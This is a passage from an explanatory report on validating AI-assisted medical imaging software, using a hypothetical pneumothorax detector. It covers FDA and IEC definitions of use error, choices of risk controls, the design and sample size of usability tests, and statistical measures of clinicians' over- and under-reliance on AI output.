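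In the risk assessment section of its AI draft guidance, FDA highlights risks that arise because users lack information, find it unclear or misunderstand it. One of its examples is a device whose performance varies between subtypes of a disease without users knowing. The pneumothorax software might find nearly all large collapses but only half of the small ones at the top of the lung. If the manual gives a single detection rate of 90 percent, a physician could read it correctly and still rely far too much on a missing outline to rule out a small collapse.

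FDA also asks manufacturers to consider knowledge tasks throughout a device's use, including installing it, interpreting its results and maintaining its performance over time. Its definition of users includes administrators who decide how to deploy a device. If hospitals can change the threshold for outlines, for example, an administrator might raise it to 70 after complaints about false alarms. A doctor who usually works at another hospital would then assume that an unmarked X-ray had scored below 50. An analysis that considers only physicians would miss the administrator's change as the cause of this error. FDA asks manufacturers to explain how users can tell which settings are in force.

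Human factors consultants Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, advise manufacturers to include over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias in this analysis. The advice is sensible, but it goes further than the risk assessment section, which mentions none of the three by name. That section is about whether users understand information, not how much weight they give it.

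Guidance on machine learning may not fill the gap either. ISO has a document on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. Its scope, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Medical devices*, includes data management, unwanted bias, information security and model training among its examples of relevant topics, but not how users respond to the output. A company that follows the standards on both usability and machine learning could therefore still leave out rows 1 and 2, with each team assuming the other had covered them.

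### Whether following a wrong output is a use error

Suppose the software outlines a skin fold, and the physician looks at it, agrees, and inserts a drain. The interface directed the physician to that spot, and the physician took the action the output seemed to call for. This could reasonably be called a use error, a device failure, or neither.

Under IEC 62366-1, a physician's action is a use error if it led to a result that the manufacturer did not intend or the physician did not expect. Neither of them wanted a drain in a healthy chest, so this case meets the definition. FDA's definition is harder to meet because, in both the 2016 guidance and the 2022 draft, the action itself must also differ from what the manufacturer expected. A company could argue that it expected physicians to follow the outlines, and that a physician who did so made no error.

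The use specification matters here. If the company specifies that the physician reads every X-ray independently, a physician who accepts an outline without doing so is departing from the expected use. If it specifies that the physician follows the outline, the company has a better argument for leaving the error out of its test, but it has also admitted that the software is effectively making the diagnosis, and it should then have to show that the software is accurate enough to do that alone. The company cannot reasonably rely on the physician as a safeguard when defending the algorithm's error rate and then decline to test whether the safeguard works.

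FDA's example of a task analysis suggests that the clinical decision to insert a drain is also part of using the software. The example breaks the use of a blood glucose meter into seven tasks, and the last three are reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do next.

Calling the event a device failure also has some support. FDA's *Human Factors*, a web page about reporting problems with devices already in use, describes a use error as an unintended outcome that was not due to a malfunction. But software that its maker describes as finding 90 percent of pneumothoraces has performed as specified, not malfunctioned, when it misses one of the other 10 percent. Even if the miss counts as a failure, it was not the sole cause of the harm, so the definition in FDA's 2016 guidance does not exclude the case. The diagram of hazards in that guidance has an overlapping area for those that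 involve both use and device failure, and this case belongs there.

Classifying a physician's belief in a wrong output as *abnormal use* would favour the manufacturer most, because IEC's process can identify the risks of abnormal use but does not assess or reduce them. One of the standard's examples is "deliberate disregard of information for safety", so a company might print "The AI may be wrong" on the screen and argue that any physician who believed a wrong output had disregarded the warning.

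That argument fails under the definition of abnormal use, which Johner Institute breaks down into three conditions: the user must consciously act or fail to act, the conduct must violate normal use, and the manufacturer must have almost no means left of controlling the risk. A physician who believes a false outline is not deliberately disregarding anything, and consulting an outline is what the product is for. The manufacturer also has plenty of controls left to try. FDA's definition now has the same elements, judging by Research Collective's account of the August 2026 revision.

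Rows 4 and 5 are less clear. A physician who ignores outlines after weeks of false alarms does so knowingly, but the habit is easy to predict and the company can reduce the number of false alarms, so the habit doesn't meet the condition about control. FDA counts inappropriate habits among use-related hazards when a manufacturer anticipated them and could have reduced the risk. A physician who doesn't notice that the patient is a child has broken the instructions by accident. Medtec China argues that accidental use on an unintended patient fits neither normal nor abnormal use in IEC 62366-1, and that manufacturers may therefore overlook such cases. Manufacturers should still analyse these cases, because FDA asks for an evaluation of reasonably foreseeable misuse, however it is classified.

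The choice of label decides what physicians will face in the test:

| How the company classifies acceptance of wrong output | What it would offer as evidence | Rows that drop out of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Device failure | Accuracy of the algorithm without users | 1 and 2 |
| Neither, only a known limit of the software | Error rates in the manual | 1 and 2 |
| Abnormal use | A warning | 1 and 2, and probably 4 and 5 |
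| Use error | Physicians' responses to wrong outputs | None |

Under the abnormal-use reading, only row 3 is certain to remain, so the company would test little more than whether physicians can interpret a number.

Treating acceptance as a use error is the best reading, but it needs a limit. Some pneumothoraces are so faint that hardly any emergency physician would see them on an X-ray. If the software misses one and the physician does too, relying on the software has made no difference, and it would be unfair to blame the interface. IEC's definition still includes that case because it depends only on the result. It would be more useful to count acceptance as a use error when physicians like the intended users would usually have got the case right without the software. The company can test this by having a separate group of such physicians read the same X-rays unaided.

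### Choosing risk controls and the trouble with a general warning

Once the company has listed the errors, it has to choose controls in the order of preference already described: safer design, then protective measures, then information and training. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA left its core expectations unchanged in August, including that companies reduce use-related risks through design as far as possible.

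The company can address row 5 through design, by having the software withhold its output for anyone under 18. No physician could then rely on it for a child, provided the age in the image file is correct. An equivalent solution for rows 1 and 2 would require an algorithm that never errs, which nobody can build. The company can make wrong outputs rarer, but it also needs a control for those that remain.

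The remaining option is protective measures. One is to ask physicians to record their own reading first, though this adds time to every X-ray in a department where time is short. Henry and Forton suggest making users check the AI's work when its confidence falls below a set level. This would help with a false outline that scored 52, but not with one that scored 96, when the physician has the strongest reason to believe the software. The company would also have to decide whether "low confidence" means a low score or a score near the threshold. If it means a low score, physicians would check a pneumothorax that the software missed with a score of 4, but they would also have to check nearly every healthy patient's X-ray.

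A notice that "the AI may be wrong" belongs in the last category. It has the usual weaknesses of information, and because it applies to every output, it also doesn't help users decide which ones to doubt. To take it entirely seriously, a physician would have to reread every X-ray from scratch, though ignoring it would lead to the right reading most of the time. A specific warning, such as "Often misses small collapses at the top of the lung", is more useful because the physician then knows where to look again.

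Adding a warning also doesn't remove the risk from the analysis. FDA recommends that manufacturers' risk assessments include every risk associated with the warnings in the labelling. If the company lists the notice as a control for row 1, the last column of the table needs a method for showing that physicians who have seen the notice still find the pneumothorax when the software misses it.

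## Designing, running and judging the validation test

The company now has a scenario for each of the five errors it is testing for, and it must build these scenarios into a session with real physicians. FDA's instructions for such a session date from 2016, and the August 2026 revision left them largely unchanged. FDA encourages manufacturers to send it a draft protocol through the pre-submission programme before any physician takes part.

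### Preparing the product, the participants and the room

Participants use the final interface or a production-equivalent copy, along with the labelling and training that customers will get. For the pneumothorax software, the interface includes the threshold for outlines as well as the screen layout. If the company moves that threshold from 50 to 60 after the test, physicians will see a product that nobody has tested. Stored X-rays with stored outputs would work as well as running the model live, provided the screen looks and responds as it will in a hospital.

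FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user population. It treats populations as distinct if they perform different tasks, or if they differ in ways that would probably affect how they interact with the device. Emergency physicians are two populations for the errors that matter most here, because a first-year trainee often can't tell a skin fold from the edge of a collapsed lung, while a doctor with 20 years of practice usually can. If hospitals can change the threshold, the administrators who do it are a third population, and the company needs at least 45 participants.

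The manufacturer's own employees cannot take part, except in tests of the rare devices that only they operate. FDA also expects participants to live in the United States, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ elsewhere. Johner Institute advises that professional users should be working in the US health system, so recruiting Americans who work in Germany is not enough.

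Most tests simulate use, and the simulation has to reproduce whatever in the environment could affect the user. FDA's examples include dim lighting, several alarms at once and distractions. For this software, that means the noise and interruptions of an emergency department.

FDA reserves actual-use testing for devices whose use is hard to simulate well, such as a prosthetic limb. A test in a working emergency department would be more realistic, but the company couldn't choose which X-rays came with wrong outputs, and any mistake could harm a patient.

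Participants should get about as much training as real users will, which may be none. Because people forget, some time has to pass between the training and the test. FDA accepts an hour's lunch break in some cases and recommends a day or more in others, particularly if forgetting is a risk. A lunch break is a poor substitute for the delay in real use, where a doctor might click through a short module on joining the department and not see a wrong outline until six weeks later.

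### Running the session

The company has to define success for every task before testing begins. This is harder for making a diagnosis than for operating a pump. When the software misses a pneumothorax, a physician who finds it has succeeded and one who sends the patient home has failed. But some physicians will record "no pneumothorax" and still order a CT scan because the patient looks unwell. If the protocol doesn't specify how to score these cases, the company will be tempted to count them as successes once it has seen the results.

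The tasks follow the order of normal work. At the July town hall, FDA said the test should include all the tasks necessary for a natural workflow, so it should include some non-critical ones. In this case, the physician opens the patient's file, reads why the patient came in, looks at the X-ray, records a reading, sees the output and decides what to do.

The protocol also has to justify how many times each participant uses the product. FDA recommends a single attempt with a defibrillator meant for the public, since a bystander will not get a second attempt. Emergency physicians look at X-rays throughout a shift, so each participant should see a long series. Scenario 4 requires a long series because the physician has to see a run of false outlines before the correct one appears.

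Participants get no help during the test. They have the manual if they would have it at work, but the moderator doesn't suggest opening it. FDA also rules out asking participants to think aloud, a common technique in formative evaluation, because people don't do it in actual use. Thinking aloud is a bigger problem when the product shows AI output, since a physician who has to explain why an outline looks right may examine it more carefully than usual.

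Observers record every use error, repeated attempt and sign of confusion. They also record *close calls*, in which a user gets into difficulty or makes an error that could cause harm but recovers in time. For example, a physician might enter a discharge, then reopen the X-ray and spot the collapse. Observers time a task only if its speed matters clinically and the protocol specifies this in advance.

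Observation cannot test everything that users need to know. For example, a health worker may have to know never to use a certain device in an oxygen-rich room, which testers cannot usefully stage. For such knowledge tasks, the moderator asks questions, which FDA wants to be open-ended and neutral. "What does a score of 55 tell you?" is open-ended, whereas "Does the score show how confident the software is, or how large the collapse is?" gives the participant two answers to choose from. With this software, the questions should come after the X-rays, because asking about the software's mistakes earlier would make physicians more alert to them.

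But the company can't replace Scenario 1 with a question, because almost any physician will say that the software can miss a pneumothorax, even a physician who has just sent home a patient whose pneumothorax it missed.

The session ends with an interview. The moderator asks about the product as a whole, then about each critical task, and finally about every error or problem the observers saw, including how it happened. Interviews cannot replace observation, because participants who made several errors may not have noticed any of them. Physicians who over-rely on the software will usually miss their errors, since nothing on the screen shows that an outline they accepted surrounded a skin fold. The moderator will have to show the X-ray again and ask what the physician saw in it before revealing that the software was wrong.

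### Tracing errors to causes and judging what remains

The analysts use the observations and interviews to look for the root cause of each error that could do serious harm. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the purge options on the screen confused them. Two participants who made no error mention the same confusion, which also helps identify the cause. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error.

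Another of FDA's examples closely resembles row 4 of the company's risk table. A user ignores a warning that the device is overheating because the device has given so many false alarms before. FDA's first suggested control is to reduce the false alarms, followed by a more prominent warning in the manual and better training. Each control would need a further test. FDA's method already covers one form of under-reliance, though FDA doesn't use that term.

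It also allows the manufacturer to set some errors aside. In a third example, a participant doesn't check a component's expiry date because they don't expect a test to include expired components. FDA calls this a *test artifact*, an error caused by unrealistic test conditions, and requires no redesign. A physician who accepted a wrong outline might say, "I assumed you'd picked cases where it worked." The company has an incentive to call that an artifact, and sometimes it would be right. But plenty of physicians also assume at work that somebody has checked the software, and that assumption is a cause of over-reliance. The interviewer therefore has to find out whether the physician would have trusted the outline in their own hospital. If a report classifies many errors as artifacts, FDA may conclude that the test was too unrealistic and should be repeated.

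After fixing what it can, the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If serious errors persist, FDA accepts them only if further reduction is impossible or impractical and the device's benefits outweigh the risk. FDA's example is a blood glucose meter whose users skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say it's "just not how I do it". Another change to the interface would probably not help, and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk.

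The maker of the pneumothorax software would find that argument harder to make. It would have to show that it had tried other designs, or had good reasons not to, before claiming that some physicians will always believe a wrong outline. It would also need evidence of the benefit, which has to come from the reader study because a validation test has no comparison group.

### Why there is no numerical pass mark

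FDA expects the results to show no errors that could both cause serious harm and be prevented or reduced by a better interface. It does not ask for a particular success rate. It describes the test as primarily qualitative, and not meant to measure how often an error occurs or to judge the interface against numerical criteria.

In *A Novel Digital Pill System for Medication Adherence Measurement and Reporting*, 17 participants completed 196 of 201 scenarios, or 97.5 percent. Although this would have met a 95 percent pass mark, a cross-functional team still reviewed the risk of each problem and decided that the product needed no changes. The errors had occurred only the first time a participant did a task. Readers can examine that reasoning and disagree with it, which they could not do if they had only the completion rate.

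A device could also meet a pass mark despite a dangerous error. If 14 of 15 nurses program a pump correctly and the fifteenth enters a tenfold overdose, the success rate is 93 percent, but that overdose could kill a patient. Under FDA's approach, the manufacturer has to explain the error regardless of the success rate.

The drawback is that much depends on the quality of the manufacturer's own explanation. The approach also suits errors that good design can almost eliminate, but some physicians will probably accept some wrong outputs however good the screen is. FDA's guidance gives reviewers no figure for how many are acceptable.

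According to Johner Institute, IEC 62366-1 requires the manufacturer's plan to state the criteria for deciding whether people can use the interface safely. The standard doesn't set those criteria, and it doesn't strictly require a test with users. A manufacturer may choose another method, such as an inspection by usability experts, if it can justify the choice. According to the companion tutorial, IEC 62366-2, summative evaluation generally involves a usability test in simulated use. IEC (2015) also lets manufacturers combine several user profiles into one group for a test.

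| | FDA | IEC 62366-1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Test with users, normally simulated | Any method the manufacturer can justify, usually a test with users |
| **What to test** | All critical tasks | All hazard-related use scenarios, or a subset chosen by severity |
| **Participants** | At least 15 from each distinct population, living in the US | Representative users, with no minimum number |
| **Criteria** | Success defined for each task, no numerical criterion for the interface | Criteria for safe use, set by the manufacturer in its plan |

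A company that sells in both markets can run the test to FDA's specification and use FDA's qualitative standard as the acceptance criterion in its plan. An expert inspection alone would be hard to justify for the pneumothorax software, because an expert can see that a score is easy to misread but can only guess how many tired doctors will believe it.

### Where the 15 users come from

The minimum of 15 rests on an experiment with office software. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, had 60 people use a program for filling in weekly timesheets. They varied in their experience with computers and with that program. She recorded the problems that the whole group encountered, then used a computer to draw random samples of different sizes from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each sample would have found. FDA reproduces the results for 100 samples of each size:

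| Users in the sample | Problems found by the worst sample | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |

(Faulkner's abstract gives the lowest figure for ten users as 80 percent.) Faulkner was challenging the popular belief that five users are enough. Sets of five did quite well on average, and one found 99 percent of the problems, but the worst missed nearly half. The worst set of 15 still found 90 percent, and doubling to 30 users raised the average by only about 2 percentage points. FDA therefore settled on 15 as a practical minimum, while noting that some types of device may need more.

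The study is weak evidence for a rule about medical devices. Faulkner tested one program, and the percentages cover only the problems that her 60 users encountered, so a problem that none of them ran into doesn't count as missed. The percentages also count all problems equally. The 3 percent that an average sample of 15 missed might be trivial in a timesheet program, but in a medical device one of them could cause a fatal error. FDA acknowledges that no formula can give the correct sample size, because the probability of running into a problem varies from person to person and isn't known before the test.

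### What 15 users can and cannot reveal

A simple formula nevertheless gives a good idea of what to expect. Suppose each user has the same probability *p* of making a certain error, independently of the others. One user avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* users avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of seeing the error at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The belief in five users came from this formula. Human Factors International traces it to work by Nielsen and Landauer, who found an average *p* of 0.31 across a set of software projects. Five users would then find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent of the problems. That is close to Faulkner's average for five users, but an average says little about the rare problems. For 15 and 30 users, the formula gives:

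| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 users | Chance of seeing it with 30 users |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% |

A test with 15 users will almost certainly expose an error that 30% of people make, but it has only slightly more than a 50% chance of exposing an error that 5% make.

The formula also shows why user groups should be tested separately. Suppose 30 percent of trainees would accept a certain wrong outline but no experienced physician would. A mixed group of 15 that includes only three trainees has a 66 percent chance of showing the error (1 − 0.7³). A group of 15 trainees has a 99.5 percent chance.

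The same reasoning applies if nobody makes the error. A true error rate of 18 percent would still produce 15 error-free sessions about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 18 percent. The software in the earlier hospital example misses 20 pneumothoraces a year. If all 15 physicians in a test caught the miss they were shown, the result would still be compatible with physicians accepting 18 percent of such misses and sending home three or four patients a year. To lower the upper bound to 5 percent, the company would need to test 59 physicians with no errors.

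One error among 15 is even less informative about the rate. The observed rate is 7 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than 1 percent to about 32 percent.

A classic validation test can find common errors and often explain them through the interviews, but it can't establish that an error is rare. This is tolerable for a confusing purge screen, because the manufacturer will fix the screen whether it confuses 5 percent of users or 30 percent. It matters more for over-reliance, because the manufacturer often can't remove the cause, and whether the product is acceptable depends on how often the error occurs.

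### How tests go wrong

Some of the worst faults are visible in the list of participants. A company might test the pneumothorax software on radiologists because it already knows some, or on emergency physicians who volunteered because they like AI. Radiologists would reject the outlined skin fold more often than the real users would. A reviewer can compare the participants' specialties and years of practice with those of the intended users described in the application, and ask how the company recruited the participants. The comparison won't reveal enthusiasm for AI unless the company asked participants about it.

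A reviewer can find leading questions in the moderator's script, which FDA has asked manufacturers to attach to the report. For example, "Did you notice that the software can miss small collapses?" encourages participants to say yes. Scenarios can also be leading. If the instructions ask the physician to "check whether the AI is correct", the test measures how well people catch errors when told to look for them. Training can have the same effect if the trainer dwells on the weaknesses being tested, so the reviewer should compare the training in the test with the training the company will provide to hospitals.

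The reviewer compares version numbers and screenshots from the test with the product in the application to check that the company tested the finished interface. A mismatch is rarely planned. It more often arises when the test exposes a problem and the company rewrites a label or moves a button, then presents the old results as evidence for the new screen. FDA expects the company to retest the changed parts, though the new test may cover only the tasks the change affects. A promise to fix a dangerous flaw in the next version isn't acceptable if the company could fix it now.

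Entries in the root cause column such as "participant did not pay attention" and "participant failed to follow the instructions" blame the user and restate the error without explaining it. A proper root cause identifies the part of the interface involved. For example, physicians may have overlooked a small collapse in one lung because an outline on the other drew their eyes. The company can address that, perhaps by asking for a separate reading of each lung.

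Companies that blame the user tend to propose more training or a new sentence in the manual. FDA doesn't accept either as a fix for errors on critical tasks unless the company supplies new data showing that it works. The rule is sensible because the participants who made the errors had already received the training and had access to the manual. If the company believes that ten more minutes of training would stop physicians from trusting a score of 96, it can train a new group, wait, and run the scenario again.

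### How often FDA objects, and what the public can see

The published figures are old and second-hand, but they all suggest that most submissions have human factors deficiencies. Renée Bailey, a human factors manager at BlackHägen Design, reports numbers that FDA presented in 2020. Of 542 human factors submissions, FDA considered only 23, or 4 percent, ready for review when they first arrived. For 510(k) applications, the figure was 11 out of 228. BONEZONE's *4 Human Factors Practices that Lead to Successful FDA Submission* (2020) reported that nearly 90 percent of 510(k) submissions receive comments on human factors.

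Neither figure is a failure rate for validation tests. A comment can be minor. Emergo by UL describes feedback ranging from one or two suggestions to many pages of deficiencies. According to Bailey, problems with the use-related risk analysis contributed to 80 percent of the deficiencies, for example because the company had left it out or had chosen the wrong tasks to test. A company can run every session perfectly and still fail for that reason, because reviewers can't use data on the wrong tasks. The figures also predate this year's guidance, which FDA hopes will reduce its requests for more information.

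Outsiders can see very little of this evidence for AI devices. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 public summaries of AI devices that FDA authorised from 2021 to 2025. They excluded 586 that contained no evidence on any of the subjects they studied, such as fairness, robustness and usability. They found evidence on usability in 136 of the remaining 519 (26 percent), or 12 percent of all the summaries they screened.

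Even 136 is probably too high as a count of human factors tests, because Salih and colleagues also counted clinician feedback and attention to how the device fits into clinical work. Many of the summaries mentioned only compliance with a standard such as IEC 62366, and few described how clinicians interacted with the AI or whether they trusted it. However, the automated search could have missed some tests because its keywords included "usability" but not "human factors", although the team also checked summaries without any keywords by hand.

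The share of analysed summaries with usability evidence fell from 36.2 percent in 2021 to 16.2 percent in 2025. Fewer companies may be testing their interfaces, or fewer may be mentioning the tests in their public summaries, which leave out most of what FDA receives. A hospital that wants to know whether emergency physicians caught the software's mistakes in testing will usually have to ask the manufacturer for the test report.

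## Measuring whether users rely on the AI when they should

A classic validation test can show that some physicians accept an outline around a skin fold, but not how often physicians accept wrong outlines or whether the same physicians would have read those X-rays correctly without the software. To find out, the company would need to compare readings with and without the software and collect many more judgements.

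In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA separates *performance validation*, which measures statistically how well a device does its job, from human factors validation. To measure reliance, the company has to test a human factors question statistically.

### A judgement before the output and another after it

The usual method comes from research on how people take advice from each other. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Since about 2020, many researchers have used this set-up with an AI as the advisor.

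For the pneumothorax software, each X-ray in the session would go through three steps:

1. The physician looks at the X-ray without any output and records a judgement.
2. The score appears, with an outline if the score is 50 or higher.
3. The physician records a final judgement, which may be the same as before.

The company chooses X-rays for which it already knows the correct diagnosis, for example from a CT scan taken soon afterwards. It can then include enough wrong AI outputs in the session, both false outlines and missed collapses. It scores how often physicians agree with right outputs separately from how often they agree with wrong ones, because a single agreement rate mixes good decisions with bad ones.

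The test records the user's judgement before showing the AI's output because agreement alone doesn't show that the user relied on the AI. If a physician has already seen a collapsed lung when the software outlines it, the outline may not have affected the decision to order a drain. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes all cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

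Suppose a physician reads 60 X-rays and disagrees with the software about 20 of them. Since the answer is either "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", exactly one of them is right each time:

| | Physician switches to the software's answer | Physician keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician began wrong, software right (12 cases)** | 9 | 3 |
| **Physician began right, software wrong (8 cases)** | 2 | 6 |

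*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses simple measures that the company could calculate from these figures. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the AI's, here 51 of 60, or 85 percent. The *switch fraction* is the share of disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer, here 11 of 20, or 55 percent. Neither shows whether the physician switched in the right cases. Accuracy after initial disagreement is more informative because it counts both the 9 good switches and the 6 good refusals, for 15 right answers out of 20, or 75 percent. But it would be the same for a physician who made all 12 good switches and only 3 good refusals, and who would be much worse at catching the software's mistakes.

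### The two ratios

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios that keep the two abilities apart. *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the user began wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share that the user corrected:

RAIR = corrected cases ÷ cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

*Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the user began right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the user kept the right answer:

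RSR = kept cases ÷ cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%

A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance. A physician who always accepts the output has an RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of zero, and one who never changes an answer has the reverse. The company has to report both figures because it could raise RAIR just by making physicians more trusting, or RSR just by making them more suspicious, whereas a better interface raises one without lowering the other.

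Neither ratio counts cases in which the physician and the software both miss a small collapse, because the two agree. These cases are dangerous because a doubtful physician who sees a score of 12 may decide not to look again or order a CT scan. The company should report separately how often physicians changed a wrong answer after the software agreed with it, and how their treatment decisions changed.

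### Taking harm and available information into account

Both ratios count every error equally. The physician in the example accepted two wrong outputs, and RSR is 75 percent whether both were false outlines, which might lead to two needless CT scans, or missed collapses, which might lead to a death.

The ratios also depend on hindsight. Suppose 19 out of 20 outlines with a score of 96 are right, and a physician who was leaning slightly towards "no pneumothorax" accepts one. That decision is sensible even if the outline turns out to be wrong, but RSR would then count it as a failure.

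Decision-theoretic measures correct both faults. The analyst assigns a value to each outcome, so that a missed collapse counts for more than a needless scan, and then compares the physician with an ideal user. This user sees the same X-ray and score, knows how reliable the software is, and makes the best use of that information. Even the ideal user would get some cases wrong, because some X-rays don't show enough to make the correct diagnosis.

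The comparison should also include users who follow a fixed rule. In the 20 disagreements above, a physician who always sided with the software would get 12 right, and one who never did would get 8. The actual physician got 15 by judging each case, three more than the better rule. A physician who does no better than that rule gains no accuracy from deciding case by case.

An evaluator can also divide the loss by cause. For simplicity, this example counts all errors equally and assumes that an ideal user could get all 20 cases right. The physician switched 11 times. With 11 switches, the most anyone could get right is 19, by making 11 of the 12 good switches and none of the 8 bad ones. So one of the physician's five errors comes from switching too rarely, and the other four come from switching in the wrong cases. A colleague who always sided with the software would get eight cases wrong, all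 from switching too often.

These problems need different remedies. The colleague may need an interface that interrupts automatic acceptance of the software's outputs. The physician is already about as willing to switch as the software's accuracy warrants, but needs help recognising which outputs are wrong.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose the values and define the ideal user. A company could choose values that favour its product, and it can only estimate how much information an X-ray contains, perhaps by giving the same images to a panel of expert radiologists. It should therefore set the values and the ideal user before the test and publish the two simple ratios alongside the result.

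### An experiment with pathologists

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured reliance on AI among 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician staff member. Of these 28 participants, 15 had more than 15 years of experience. Each participant looked at images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

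The participants first made estimates for 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen, along with the cells it had detected and example images meant to explain its reasoning. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images and no limit for the rest. The researchers used a working model's real errors. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others, some of which came from collections it had not been trained on.

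The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the level required for one common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38. So although the estimates became more accurate on average, these switches led to more wrong answers about whether the sequencing requirement was met.

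Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 percent, which is the 38 cases divided by all 560 judgements. This is a fair measure of how often the error occurred in the whole session, but not of how often participants gave in to wrong advice. Most of the judgements offered no opportunity for the error, because the AI was right or the participant had started out wrong. The study does not report how many did. If the number was 190, a made-up figure, participants gave in 20 percent of the time, and their RSR was 80 percent. A manufacturer could make over-reliance look rare by choosing the larger denominator, so a reviewer should always ask which denominator was used.

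Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who says 24 percent one day might say 27 percent two weeks later. Nobody did the second round without the AI, so the experiment cannot show how many answers would have crossed the cutoff anyway. The same doubt applies to the 29 corrections.

#### What time pressure changed

Participants gave in as often with the time limit as without it, with 19 overturned judgements in each condition. But their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. This is weak evidence because, with so few cases and a wide spread, the gap of 8 points has a standard error of about 6 and could easily be chance.

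There is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general. When the output is a number, researchers can measure the *weight of advice*, which is how far the user moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who starts at 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. Its average rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. A countdown on each image isn't much like the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting, and emergency physicians may react differently to a full waiting room.

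The participants distinguished good advice from bad to some extent. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that difference may come from looking at the slide a second time, which would tend to move estimates towards the truth even without an AI. But 0.30 is well above zero, so bad predictions still moved estimates towards them.

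More experienced participants gave the AI less weight. That protects them from its mistakes but, as the researchers point out, may also lead them to ignore good advice. For the pneumothorax software, this is another reason to report both ratios separately for trainees and experienced physicians.

### Reader studies and the human-device team

Makers of diagnostic software often already run a reader study, which could supply most of this evidence. Clinicians usually read the images with and without the AI in two sessions several weeks apart, so that they forget the images in between. Half normally start with the AI and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

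The FDA draft explains when such a study is appropriate in a passage called "Assessing the Performance of the Human-Device Team". Devices range from nearly autonomous systems to aids that leave interpretation and decisions to a person. For the more autonomous ones, FDA may put more weight on *standalone performance*, meaning how often the model's output is correct with no user involved. An evaluation of an aid tests whether the intended user does at least as well with the new device as alone or with another device. Some products need both kinds of evidence.

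According to the draft, reader studies are typically the primary evidence for medical imaging AI that helps clinicians make decisions. The pneumothorax software is this kind of AI, and the special controls for its probable device type require evidence from readers anyway. A standalone test would still be useful, because the company needs to know which outputs are wrong before it can measure how physicians respond to them.

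#### Multi-reader multi-case analysis

In the most common design, many physicians each read the same large set of X-rays under both conditions. If 15 physicians read 200 X-rays each, the company has 3,000 readings per condition, but it can't analyse them as independent results. A cautious physician will be cautious on all 200 X-rays, and all 15 physicians will find a faint collapse hard to see. *Multi-reader multi-case analysis* accounts for both patterns, so the result also applies to physicians and patients outside the study.

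Let *d* be the average improvement with the AI, from *R* readers and *C* cases. In simplified form, its uncertainty has three parts:

variance of *d* = σ²(readers) ÷ *R* + σ²(cases) ÷ *C* + σ²(remainder) ÷ (*R* × *C*)

The uncertainty in the estimated benefit comes partly from differences in benefit between physicians, partly from differences between X-rays, and partly from everything else, including chance variation in a single reading. The company can't make up for a shortage of physicians by adding X-rays. Suppose the true benefit varies between physicians with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With five physicians, the standard error cannot fall below 5 ÷ √5, or about 2.2 points, even if they read a million X-rays. With 20 physicians, the minimum is about 1.1 points.

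In its draft, FDA similarly warns that an analysis of repeated observations of the same patient can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow if it ignores the correlation between them. FDA also asks manufacturers to set their success criteria in advance and to base the main conclusion on a confidence interval instead of a single best estimate. It recommends subgroup analyses, including by the user's skill level where relevant.

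The improvement may be a difference in *sensitivity* (the share of real collapses that physicians find), in *specificity* (the share of healthy lungs they correctly clear), or in the *area under the curve*. The last is the probability that a physician rates a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapse as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. All three are averages over the X-rays the software got right and those it got wrong.

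### Why a better average is not enough

Suppose physicians read 100 X-rays, and the software is right about 90 of them:

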